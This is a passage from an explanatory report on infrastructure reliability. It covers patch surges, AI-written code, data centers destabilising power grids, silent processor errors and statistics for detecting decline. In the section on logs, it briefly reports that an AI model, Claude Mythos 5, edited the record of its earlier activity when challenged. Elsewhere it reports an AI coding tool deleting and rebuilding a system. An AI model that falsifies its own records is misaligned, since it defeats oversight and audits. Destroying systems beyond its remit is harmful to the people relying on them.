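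The first figure is roughly right. CVE, an international catalog that gives each publicly known flaw a number, gained about 48,000 flaws in 2025. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes a newer PHP flaw numbered 115,560, so the year's numbers had reached at least that by 19 November 2026. At that pace the year would end at about 131,000, or 2.7 times the 2025 total. The real rise is probably smaller, because software companies reserve numbers in blocks and leave some unused. The count also does not measure danger, because a trivial flaw adds one to it, just as PHP2Shell does.

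The figure of minus seven days seems to come from *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report by Google's security company Mandiant. If so, it describes attacks in 2025, before most of the AI discoveries that Perlroth was writing about. For a single flaw,

time to exploit = date of the first known attack − date of the patch

For PHP2Shell this is 17 October minus 21 October, or minus four days. A negative number means that someone attacked before a patch existed.

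An average of minus seven days can occur even when attackers usually exploit flaws after the patch is released. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The mean is (9 × 5 − 115) / 10, or minus seven days, but defenders had five days to install nine of the ten patches. The calculation also leaves out flaws that nobody ever attacks, which are the large majority.

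A negative time to exploit is also a poor reason to test patches less. Cutting testing from two weeks to two days cannot prevent an attack that happened a week before the patch came out. The better reason to hurry is that many more attackers usually exploit a flaw once they can study the patch, as happened with PHP2Shell.

### When a slower patch is worse

Testing is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than attackers can do in the meantime. Waiting is the worse choice when

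daily chance of a break-in × days of testing × cost of a break-in > fall in the change failure rate × cost of a fault

Suppose ten days of testing would cut the chance that a patch causes an outage from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, and an outage would cost $1 million. The testing would save $2,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $20 million, waiting is worse than patching immediately whenever the chance of a break-in during those ten days is above about 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000 per day.

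The firewall attack reached 25 of about 19,000 exposed devices, or 1 in 760, within four days of the PHP patch. Under these invented costs, that single attacker created 13 times the risk that would justify skipping the tests. For a payroll server that nobody can reach from the internet, the risk from the same flaw might be hundreds of times lower, and ten days of testing would be sensible. A company that rushes every patch therefore takes on extra outages on servers like this for very little protection.

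An outage in a hospital's medication system might do as much harm as a break-in, in which case the threshold would be 20 times higher.

PHP's developers did not treat every flaw as an emergency. Two days after the October release, someone published another flaw that could let an attacker run commands on a server. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 26 October that a further flaw, apparently this one, would not get an emergency patch. The developers were still preparing the repair on 19 November. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that gave attackers a new way to do what the October patch had been meant to stop, which meant more work for operators who had hurried to install that patch.

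The most harmful delay in the PHP case was probably the one that began in 2024, when the developers hesitated over which repair was safest. Nobody knew how to exploit the memory problem then, so website owners could have tested a repair for weeks before installing it. Because of the delay, they all had to install one within hours, while attackers were already trying to get in.

### AI-written code

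AI also increases the number of changes by writing new software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

This is reassuring about the quality of each change, but less so about reliability, because twice as many changes with the same failure rate still cause twice as many faults. Counting reversals also misses some failures, since programmers often fix a bad change with another change, and nobody reverses a change with a hidden defect until the defect causes trouble. The study covers one company, which may have reviewed its code more carefully than most.

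The Financial Times has linked AI tools to service failures at Amazon, but the company disputes how much AI was to blame. In February 2026 the newspaper reported that in December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had deleted and rebuilt a system it was working on, which interrupted a cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the interruption had affected only a tool for tracking costs, in one part of China, and that the real mistake was giving an engineer permissions that were too broad. In March the newspaper described an internal Amazon note that listed AI-assisted changes among the causes of a series of failures. Amazon said that only one of those incidents had involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal page, and that none had involved code written by AI.

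Even by Amazon's account, AI tools played some part in two failures. In one, an AI tool had enough access to delete a working system, and in the other, a person trusted an AI tool's advice. Neither failure is evidence that AI writes worse code than people do. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the engineers, and outsiders don't have the records to check its account.

### A passing cleanup or lasting instability

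Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini interviewed, thinks the surge in patches will peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems. He compares it to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. Barmann cites experts who expect outages like those of November to continue for several months.

A simple model partly supports Steinhauer. In it, a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, and developers add 20 new ones a month. Before AI, researchers found and repaired 2 percent of the flaws, or 20, each month, so the total stayed the same. With AI, they find 20 percent a month. The number of monthly patches jumps from 20 to 200, then falls to about 32 after a year and eventually returns to 20. By then only 100 hidden flaws are left, so the software is much safer and the extra work has ended.

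In the long run, the number of patches in this model depends only on how many new flaws developers add. If AI doubles the amount of new code and its quality stays the same, developers add 40 flaws a month, and patches settle at 40 a month instead of 20. The program would then have 200 hidden flaws, still far fewer than the original 1,000, but its users would have to keep installing twice as many patches as they did before AI. Whether this causes more outages would depend mostly on whether testing catches up.

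The model assumes that today's AI tools could eventually find every flaw. A better AI model might find kinds of flaws that earlier ones missed, so each new generation could start another surge. Volz mentioned a flaw in the programming language Java as an example of problems in decades-old code that no person had spotted. The further PHP flaws that came to light after October also suggest that one round of repairs is not enough, even for code that several security companies have just examined.

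Steinhauer's view is most convincing for large companies that can afford to keep checking their software, but much of the internet depends on smaller groups. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Washington Spectator. More reports of flaws will not help much if there are too few people to act on them. AI could do more of the testing as well as the searching for flaws, which would shorten the rush, but at PHP a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

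The cleanup is hardest for owners of software that nobody repairs anymore. Greig reports Cisco's estimate that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. An old flaw did these owners little harm while no one knew about it, but attackers can now read a description of it and study the patch. The owners have to replace the system, disconnect it from the internet or hope that nobody tries to break in.

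## Data centers and the stability of power grids

A data center can make a power grid less reliable even without an attack or a software failure. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and AI is the main reason for their growth. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in *The Stated Policies Scenario* (November 2026) that the world's data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025. The increase would average nearly 60 gigawatts (GW), which is more than Eskom's power stations could produce if all of them were working.

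### Four kinds of strain

Data centers can thin a grid's reserves. Power companies keep more capacity than they expect to need, because plants break down and cold weather raises demand. Engineers express the spare capacity as

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) / peak demand

A region with 115 GW of capacity and a peak of 100 GW has a margin of 15 percent. If data centers add 10 GW to the peak and companies build only 4 GW of new capacity, the margin falls to about 8 percent. Nobody would notice the difference on an ordinary day, but load shedding would be more likely on a very cold morning when several plants are offline.

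Rapid swings in demand are a separate problem. When a company trains an AI model, thousands of chips calculate at once and then pause to exchange results, so their power use can jump up and down within seconds. If the jumps match the frequency at which a generator's shaft naturally twists, the vibrations can build up. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* cites a paper in which scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned that these swings could physically damage grid equipment.

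Data centers may also disconnect at the same time, because their protective equipment reacts the same way to the same disturbance. They can also distort the voltage waveform. In North America, the voltage at an outlet should rise and fall in a smooth wave 60 times a second. Computers and other electronics often draw current in pulses, which adds faster ripples, called harmonics, to that wave.

It is unclear how much of this strain comes from AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, counts AI training centers, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers together as "computational loads".

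### The Virginia event of July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Within minutes, data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts (MW) had disconnected from the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs the event but does not name the location. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, says it happened in the territory of Dominion, Virginia's largest power company.

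The line's controls switched it off and then tried several times to switch it back on. This usually works, because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, last only a moment. The failed arrester was a permanent fault, so every attempt caused another short circuit. Six short circuits occurred in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Together, the six dips lasted about a third of a second.

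Data centers with backup batteries switch to them instantly when the grid voltage drops, and many return to the grid as soon as it recovers. Some also count the dips, and typically, after three within a minute, they move to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Some other data centers use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries, and their staff usually have to switch them back by hand too.

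The counting rule makes sense for a single building, since three dips in a minute may mean the grid is about to fail. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, blames a lack of coordination between this rule and the line's repeated attempts to reconnect. Data center companies had used the same designs on campus after campus, which made a common-mode failure likely. If the utility had spaced out the attempts to keep the dips to two in any minute, the typical counter would not have triggered, but the line would have stayed off longer after a harmless fault.

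The data centers disconnected all 1,500 MW themselves, and from inside them the switch to backup power looked like a success. NERC had to talk to the owners to find out why it had happened, and it published its review six months after the event. Investigators could easily miss a problem like this if they looked only for malfunctioning equipment.

### Why losing demand is dangerous

A grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. When a large load disappears, the generators meet less resistance and speed up, which raises the grid's frequency above 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If the frequency rises too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, and the surplus of power can turn into a shortage. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines, and high voltage can damage equipment or cause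 more disconnections.

In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 percent above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off capacitors, which raise voltage. NERC did not consider either change dangerous. American standards allow generators to disconnect if the frequency stays above 60.5 Hz. If frequency rises in proportion to the lost demand, reaching that level would take a loss of about 16,000 MW, ten times as much as Virginia lost. This estimate is crude and applies only to the grid that covers the eastern half of the continent. Texas has its own, much smaller grid, where the same loss would raise the frequency much further.

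Voltage is probably the more immediate danger in Virginia, because it depends on local conditions and the state has the world's largest concentration of data centers. On 22 July 2026 another 230-kilovolt line failed there. Data centers using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage so much that a second group, using 1,099 MW, also disconnected. The first group's switch to backup power was another common-mode failure, and it set off a small cascade. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by almost 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 percent.

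It was the largest event of its kind that PJM had experienced. A drop in February 2025 was about the size of the one in 2024 by PJM's figures, though Utility Dive reports that NERC puts it at 1,800 MW. In July 2026, PJM's operators brought generation and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 that the standard allows, and the grid suffered no significant harm. The events have been getting bigger but have not yet caused a blackout. In Texas, the *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* from Texas RE, the regional reliability body, still described such problems as "faint signals", but Savalia points out that the number of events there has been climbing since 2023.

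### Alerts and slow rules

NERC (2026) acknowledged in April that existing planning studies had failed to predict the load losses. It had issued an alert in September 2025, and the replies showed that most power companies lacked adequate procedures for computational loads.

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a more serious alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It lists seven "Essential Actions", including collecting data centers' protection settings, testing how their equipment responds to voltage changes, and installing devices that record what happens during a fault. The recorders would make attribution much easier. The actions are voluntary, and companies are only required to report their progress.

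The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, decided that voluntary measures were too slow. On 16 July, six days before the largest event, it ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards by the end of 2026. PJM says these standards will not specify how severe a dip data centers must tolerate without disconnecting, and expects that requirement in 2027. Texas's own rules took effect sooner, on 1 August 2026. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

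Wind and solar farms also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and they too moved from voluntary guidelines to mandatory standards. Data centers may be harder to change. Savalia says some existing equipment cannot tolerate larger disturbances, and some of the necessary design changes will take years.

### The dispute over household power

In December 2024 Bloomberg published an investigation, *AI needs so much power its making yours worse*, which linked data centers to distorted electricity in American homes. It used readings from about a million plug-in sensors made by Whisker Labs, a company that sells them mainly to detect electrical fire hazards. The sensors measure total harmonic distortion (THD), which compares the ripples with the main wave:

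THD = √(V₂² + V₃² + V₄² + …) / V₁

V₁ is the voltage of the main wave, V₂ is the voltage of the ripple at twice its frequency, and so on. If the main wave is 120 volts and the ripples are 6 and 4.5 volts, THD is √(6² + 4.5²) / 120, or about 6 percent. A widely used engineering standard recommends no more than 8 percent in homes. EC&M's *Understanding Total Harmonic Distortion* (2024) warns that sustained high levels can damage customers' appliances and utility equipment.

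Data Center Dynamics' *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid* reports that more than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of significant data center activity, and that 3.7 million people live in the most affected areas. According to CleanTechnica, more than a third of the sensors in the Chicago area showed sustained high readings over nine months.

ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago, questioned the accuracy of Whisker Labs' readings and the assumptions behind them. Dominion objected that most new data centers in Virginia need their own substation and transformer, which isolates them from the circuits that supply nearby homes. Separate substations should reduce the distortion that reaches homes but may not eliminate it, because they still connect to the same transmission network.

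Proximity alone is weak evidence that data centers cause the distortion. If half of all sensors are within 20 miles of a data center, chance alone would put about half of the worst readings there. Data centers also cluster around cities, as do factories and other equipment that distorts voltage. Bloomberg found the pattern in rural areas too, which partly answers the objection about cities. But even Data Phoenix, which calls the findings too compelling to ignore, accepts that the analysis cannot identify a single cause with full certainty.

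A better test would measure distortion in the same homes before and after a data center opens, and compare the change with the change in homes elsewhere. It would also need readings from the data center's own connection to the grid. Utilities could collect these, but regulators don't usually require such detailed measurements. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to suspect that data centers contribute to the distortion in some places, but nobody can say by how much.

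If the effect is real, the degradation would be unusually hard to notice. A family whose refrigerator breaks after eight years instead of twelve will blame the manufacturer. Carrie Bentley, an energy consultant interviewed by Bloomberg, called harmonics "a nice problem" because they are easy to fix once found.

### Measured reliability and forecast shortages

Data centers have not measurably made power less reliable for American households. Outside major events, the average customer's time without power (SAIDI) is still about two hours a year, a figure EIA repeated in August 2026.

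That figure would not show thinner reserves, though, because most interruptions begin on local lines and plants can deteriorate for some time before power cuts follow, as Eskom's did before cuts returned to South Africa. Plant breakdowns give an earlier warning, and they have become more common in the United States and Canada. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC's annual review found that the grid performed reliably in 2025 but that conventional plants' forced outage rate, which measures unplanned breakdowns, rose to 9.2 percent from the usual 7 to 8 percent. Coal and gas plants lost 58.9 TWh more than before, equivalent to switching off 6.7 GW of power stations for the whole year.

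NERC points to old coal units and the strain of starting and stopping plants designed to run steadily as causes of this measured decline. Data centers did not cause it, but their growing demand makes each breakdown matter more. Performance in extreme cold has improved. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reports that unplanned outages fell sharply during those storms and that operators avoided planned blackouts.

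Forecasts are more alarming than the record so far. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, compared with a planning target of one day in ten years. The shortages would probably lead to load shedding rather than a general blackout. NERC's long-term assessment of January 2026 rated 13 of 23 areas at elevated or high risk of shortages within five years. In March, NERC's chief executive told Congress that the outlook was worsening (Robb, 2026).

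Such forecasts can be wrong. Utility Dive reports that David Patton, who monitors electricity markets, said an earlier NERC forecast had missed more than 8 GW of potential capacity in the Midwest. NERC blamed the omission on mismatched data. NERC also counts only data centers whose developers have made commitments, so it expects its growth estimates to be conservative. Yet by the summer of 2026, several regions had lowered their forecasts because large loads were connecting more slowly than expected, according to NERC's summer assessment, which NAES quotes. Peak demand across all regions still rose by more than 11 GW in a year.

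NERC lowered its summer risk rating from elevated to normal in three central areas, including Texas, and the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Solar Energy and Storage Reduces Risk of Outages* credits new solar plants and batteries. For the winter of 2026–27, NERC expects higher demand in 21 of 23 regions but a better supply of power than last year, according to Skinner's *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (2026). The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026) reports that FERC also sees more generation but warns that data centers leave less margin for error in extreme cold.

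### Data centers that support the grid

The switch to backup power that surprised grid operators in Virginia can help when operators request it. During a shortage this winter, they can seek emergency authority from the Department of Energy to order data centers to run on their own generators. Developments Today's *Flexible demand is becoming a grid resource* reports that NERC cut its forecast of Texas's net summer demand by 3.7 GW, or 4.6 percent, because operators there can now reduce more data center load in an emergency. Batteries could also help, and the IEA estimates that data centers worldwide could have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

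Some data centers can also use less power by working more slowly. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 Nvidia chips by 25 percent for three hours while demand on the local grid was high. It slowed or paused jobs that could wait and left urgent ones alone. Ten such cuts a year would be equivalent to losing 7.5 hours of full-power work, less than 0.1 percent of the year.

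Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing American power plants could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new customers accepted cuts equal to 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity use. The estimate leaves out limits on transmission lines, so the real figure is probably lower. The Phoenix trial was also far smaller than a large AI campus, which may have hundreds of thousands of chips. Companies that answer users' questions in real time can postpone less of their work than companies training models.

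A data center that can adjust its power use over several hours can still disconnect in a fraction of a second when a line fails. Preventing this requires different protection settings. Operators also need to control how the load comes back, because thousands of machines resuming work at once could cause another sudden imbalance. NERC recommends that utilities and large customers agree in advance on how quickly the customers may reconnect.

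## How a slow decline can be detected

Some processors in data centers cause silent data corruption, giving wrong answers without any error signal. A service that depends on such a processor can get worse for months before anyone suspects the hardware. Engineers can look for these processors by repeating a calculation on a healthy machine and comparing the answers, but nobody can test a country's hospitals or power grid this way.

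### Processors that miscalculate

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Meta, then called Facebook, traced files missing from a database to one faulty processor. Before unpacking a compressed file, the software calculated the file's size and skipped the file if the size was zero. The machine with the faulty processor sometimes got zero for files that were not empty, and its logs showed no sign of the error.

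The engineers recorded every step on every machine to find the faulty one, then simplified the task until the error became consistent. It came from a single core, one of the processor's calculating units. This core always gave 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, but correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². They eventually cut the test that reproduced the fault from 430,000 lines of low-level code to 60, and used it to find other defective machines.

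In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Govindaraju and other Google engineers call such units "mercurial" cores. According to the extracts in *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post about both papers, Google noticed them when a large data-analysis system began to give wrong answers after a small software change. The change was correct, but it made the servers run some rarely used instructions more often, and on a few machines those instructions malfunctioned. Another core encrypted data wrongly but reversed the error when decrypting, so the error appeared only when a different core tried to read the data.

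Both companies found these faults far more often than they had expected. Google reported a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines, and Meta found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Later estimates are similar. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one device in a thousand. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the same estimate for Google's chips.

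Factory tests miss these chips partly because the tests are short. Mitra and colleagues found that a typical faulty processor gave one wrong result in about 1,200 hours of checking. If the errors came at random, a ten-minute test would catch such a chip about once in 7,000 tries. But the errors depend on the data, the voltage and the temperature, so a well-chosen test is much more likely to find the fault, though a badly chosen one may never find it.

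Meta therefore keeps testing processors after deploying them. One tool, Fleetscanner, tests machines while they are out of service for maintenance and covers them all every 45 to 60 days. Another, Ripple, runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers all the machines in days. Meta (2022) recommends using both approaches. A newer Meta tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for cores on which ordinary programs fail in unusual ways, without running any tests. Meta says it does 41 percent better than the testing methods.

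Google's figures for one type of server also suggest that testing is not enough. Tests before deployment caught 12 percent of the defective machines, and the rest were already in use when they were found. Later tests caught another 29 percent, engineers found 49 percent by following up crashes and other suspicious events, and checks built into important software caught the last 10 percent.

The cause of a defect can be hard to establish even when the chip is available to examine. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to their makers for analysis, choosing the ones that seem most worth studying. The makers could not reproduce any fault in 36 percent of those.

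### Errors in AI training

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip can corrupt the work of all the others. Meta describes cases in which training seems to continue normally while the model stops improving, and engineers may need weeks or months to notice.

Faults like this are fairly common at that scale. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta report on training runs with 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. Hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, and silent data corruption accounted for 1.4 percent of the failures, or about one every eight days.

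The size of an error doesn't reliably predict its harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later steps and do lasting damage. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) paired healthy machines with faulty ones and found that the effects differed from one faulty machine to another. For errors that noticeably affect training, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, propose watching for suspicious updates to the model and repeating the latest training step when one appears. This worked in their experiments, but their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards.

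Zheng and colleagues studied 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In one case, engineers started the same training job ten times from the same saved point. The model's error rate jumped in the first two runs but stayed normal in the next two, so the engineers suspected the hardware. In several later runs the error rate jumped again, but at different steps. This supported their suspicion, because a software bug would probably have appeared at the same step every time. The engineers had often spent days or weeks looking for bugs that did not exist before considering a faulty chip.

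Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of ByteDance's faulty GPUs. Temperature sensors and error counters showed nothing unusual either. About 40 percent of the faulty GPUs first went wrong around a year after installation, so passing a test on the first day would have been weak evidence that a GPU would stay reliable.

To find a faulty chip, ByteDance now repeats the exact calculation that went wrong. Its system splits the machines into two groups, gives both the same data and compares their results at a few points to find where they diverge. It then compares every layer of the calculation in the suspect group with a healthy group until it finds the chip. The company has handled 40 incidents this way and cut diagnosis time from days to less than an hour.

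The comparison works only if healthy machines give identical answers, which they normally don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. ByteDance therefore had to keep the order of every operation the same. Otherwise, ordinary variation can hide the fault, as when running a job on fewer GPUs changed the result more than a faulty GPU did. Closer monitoring can also make a fault harder to detect. When the researchers recorded more detail on two of the faulty GPUs, the extra work changed the timing and the chips made fewer errors.

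Repeating a calculation on a second machine can also help to separate bad hardware from bad software. If a healthy machine gets a different answer, the original chip is probably at fault. If both get the same wrong answer, the software is a more likely cause. The fast16 malware spread to the second machine so that both would give the same wrong answer.

### Control charts and running totals

A country instead has to compare its failures with its own past, and the number of failures varies by chance. Suppose a country averages 4 major outages a month, and they happen independently. The monthly count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. Here that is 2, so a month with 6 outages is not unusual.

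Factory engineers have used control charts since the 1920s to separate this kind of variation from a real change. They plot each month's count against a limit, usually three standard deviations above the average, which here is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. If nothing has changed, a month with more than 10 outages occurs about once in 29 years. If the average doubles to 8, the chart triggers an alarm after about five months. But if the average rises only to 5, the alarm takes about six years, because the chart compares each month with the limit separately, so slightly bad months don't add up.

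CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, remembers them. It keeps a running total of how far each month departs from normal:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Sₜ is the new total, Sₜ₋₁ is last month's total and xₜ is this month's number of outages. The reference value k lies between the normal rate and the rate to be detected, so 4.5 is a sensible choice for detecting a rise from 4 to 5 outages a month. With this value, six months with 5, 3, 6, 7, 4 and 6 outages give totals of 0.5, 0, 1.5, 4, 3.5 and 5. The total falls back to zero when outages are few and climbs when most months are slightly worse than normal.

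Setting the alarm at a total of 14 would make false alarms roughly as rare as on the control chart. A rise to 5 outages a month would then set off the alarm after about two years on average, compared with six on the control chart. The two methods detect a rise to 8 about equally fast.

Two years is still a long time, and a better formula would not help much. Suppose an analyst plans a single test that has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a one-sided test) and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from λ₀ to λ₁. The number of months of data required is approximately

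n = ((1.645√λ₀ + 0.842√λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₀))²

Detecting a rise from 4 to 5 outages a month takes 27 months of data. In that time, the old rate would produce 108 outages on average, and the test raises an alarm above about 125. The new rate would produce an average of 135 and would exceed 125 about four times in five. By the time the analyst can be reasonably confident of the rise, the country has had about 27 extra outages. A rise from 4 to 8 a month can be detected in two months.

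An analyst who ran this test every month would have a much higher than 5 percent chance of getting at least one false alarm. The same is true of anyone who tracks 100 services, since about five of them would seem to be getting worse by chance alone.

### When the count misleads

The 27-month figure applies when the analyst knows the old rate exactly. If the analyst has to estimate that rate from an equally long period beforehand, the test needs about 56 months of data on each side of the change. Outages also tend to cluster. If clustering doubles the variance of the monthly count relative to a Poisson distribution, the wait doubles to 54 months, even with a known rate.

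Pooling outage data from several companies makes a decline detectable sooner. If one company goes from 4 outages a month to 5, it could take more than two years to distinguish the increase from bad luck. If ten similar companies each have the same increase, their combined count rises from 40 to 50 a month, and the test needs less than three months. This is probably the best statistical argument for making companies report outages to one place.

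A change in reporting can look like a decline in reliability. Suppose companies have always had 5 outages a month but disclosed only 4. If they start to disclose all 5, the public count rises, and an analyst cannot tell from the count alone whether outages have become more frequent. To find out, the analyst can measure the service directly, for instance with a program that tries to log in every minute.

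GitHub had 25 incidents in the first ten months of 2025 and 60 in the same months of 2026. If the true rate had stayed the same and the incidents were independent, the chance of a rise at least this steep would be about 1 in 10,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. But the test cannot show how much of the rise came from fuller reporting, heavier use or the move to Microsoft's cloud.

### From a trend to a cause

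An investigator trying to learn why a service is getting worse needs records from before the trouble began. The defect behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage had been in place for more than three months before the outage. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days might have learned which servers froze but not what had changed on them. Recording who approved each change and whether a person or an AI tool wrote it would also help, because otherwise nobody can later compare the failure rates of human-written and AI-written changes.

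Logs are not always reliable. Stuxnet showed operators at Natanz recordings of normal readings, and Claude Mythos 5 edited the record of its earlier activity when someone challenged it. Investigators therefore need copies stored where the system under investigation cannot alter them. Even an unaltered log may contain nothing useful, as Meta's engineers found.

Comparison groups can separate the effect of one cause from other changes at the same time. Suppose hospitals that adopt an AI tool for software updates go from 4 outages a month to 7, while similar hospitals without it go from 4 to 6. The tool's apparent effect is (7 − 4) − (6 − 4), or one extra outage a month rather than three. Neprash and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to estimate deaths from ransomware.

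The estimate would be wrong if the hospitals that adopted the tool would have become less reliable anyway, perhaps because they had lost their best technicians. The problem is harder when every hospital relies on the same AI model or cloud provider, because a fault in it would affect both groups and the subtraction would remove the effect the investigator was looking for.

Engineers can create a comparison group by making changes in stages. Suppose an operator installs a patch on 500 of its 1,000 servers, chosen at random, and in the next week 12 patched servers and 4 unpatched ones fail. If the patch had no effect, at least 12 of the 16 failures would occur in the patched group only about 4 percent of the time. The operator therefore has good reason to pause the rollout and investigate while half of the servers still run the old software.

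Staging works best for faults that appear quickly. Microsoft would have had to wait from July to November to see its defect cause failures, which no one would do for a security fix. When the servers failed, their traffic moved to others, so patched servers could have brought down unpatched ones and made the comparison unreliable. Staging also leaves some servers exposed while attackers study the patch.

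Who investigates also matters. Eskom and its former chief executive still disagree about sabotage, and each has a reputation to defend. In the hypothetical power grid described by Thapa and colleagues, an AI assistant gives operators bad advice, and it is unclear whether the grid operator or the assistant's supplier is responsible. Each would have a reason to blame the other. An outside body that could demand records from both would be better able to decide.

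In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed cyberattacks, but it could not compel evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. Even a good investigation of one accident may not explain a trend, such as GitHub's nine incidents in May 2026.

### What companies have to report

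American power companies have to report much more about their failures than software companies do. Each year utilities give the Energy Information Administration the average duration and frequency of their customers' interruptions, with and without major events, and the agency publishes the figures. They must also tell the Department of Energy promptly about serious disturbances, such as a loss of power to more than 50,000 customers for an hour. Anyone can therefore check whether a utility's reliability is getting worse, but can learn little about the causes from the figures.

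Telephone companies report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission, which keeps the reports confidential. There is no official count of software outages, so the public has to rely on Downdetector and on what software companies disclose. Gioino notes that these companies disclose their outages one at a time, if at all.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 law, will fill part of this gap. Its final rule would give companies 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still awaiting approval on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

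The 2024 proposal would have covered an estimated 316,244 organizations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Many companies asked for a narrower rule, and CISA held more public meetings in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The government has not released the final text. According to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 note from the law firm Wiley, companies could still contest issues including which organizations the rule covers and which kinds of incident they must report.

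CISA seems to understand the value of pooling reports. In November it introduced a more detailed form for reporting incidents, partly to connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. But CIRCIA covers only incidents that happen "without lawful authority", so an outage caused by a company's own faulty update would probably not count. If the companies' and the FAA's explanations are right, hardly any of the American outages of November 2026 would have counted.

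Two European Union laws do cover accidents. The NIS2 directive applies mainly to medium and large organizations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, transport and cloud computing. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month of that notice. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, but 19 of the 27 had not fully done so by May 2025. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied directly to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, and requires them to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and no later than 24 hours after learning of it.

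| Rules | Who reports | Accidents without an attacker | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity reporting | Power companies | Covered | Yearly figures for each utility |
| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | Operators of critical infrastructure | Probably not covered | Anonymous summaries |
| NIS2 | Mainly medium and large organizations in 18 sectors | Covered | No running count required |
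| DORA | Financial companies | Covered | Yearly anonymous totals |

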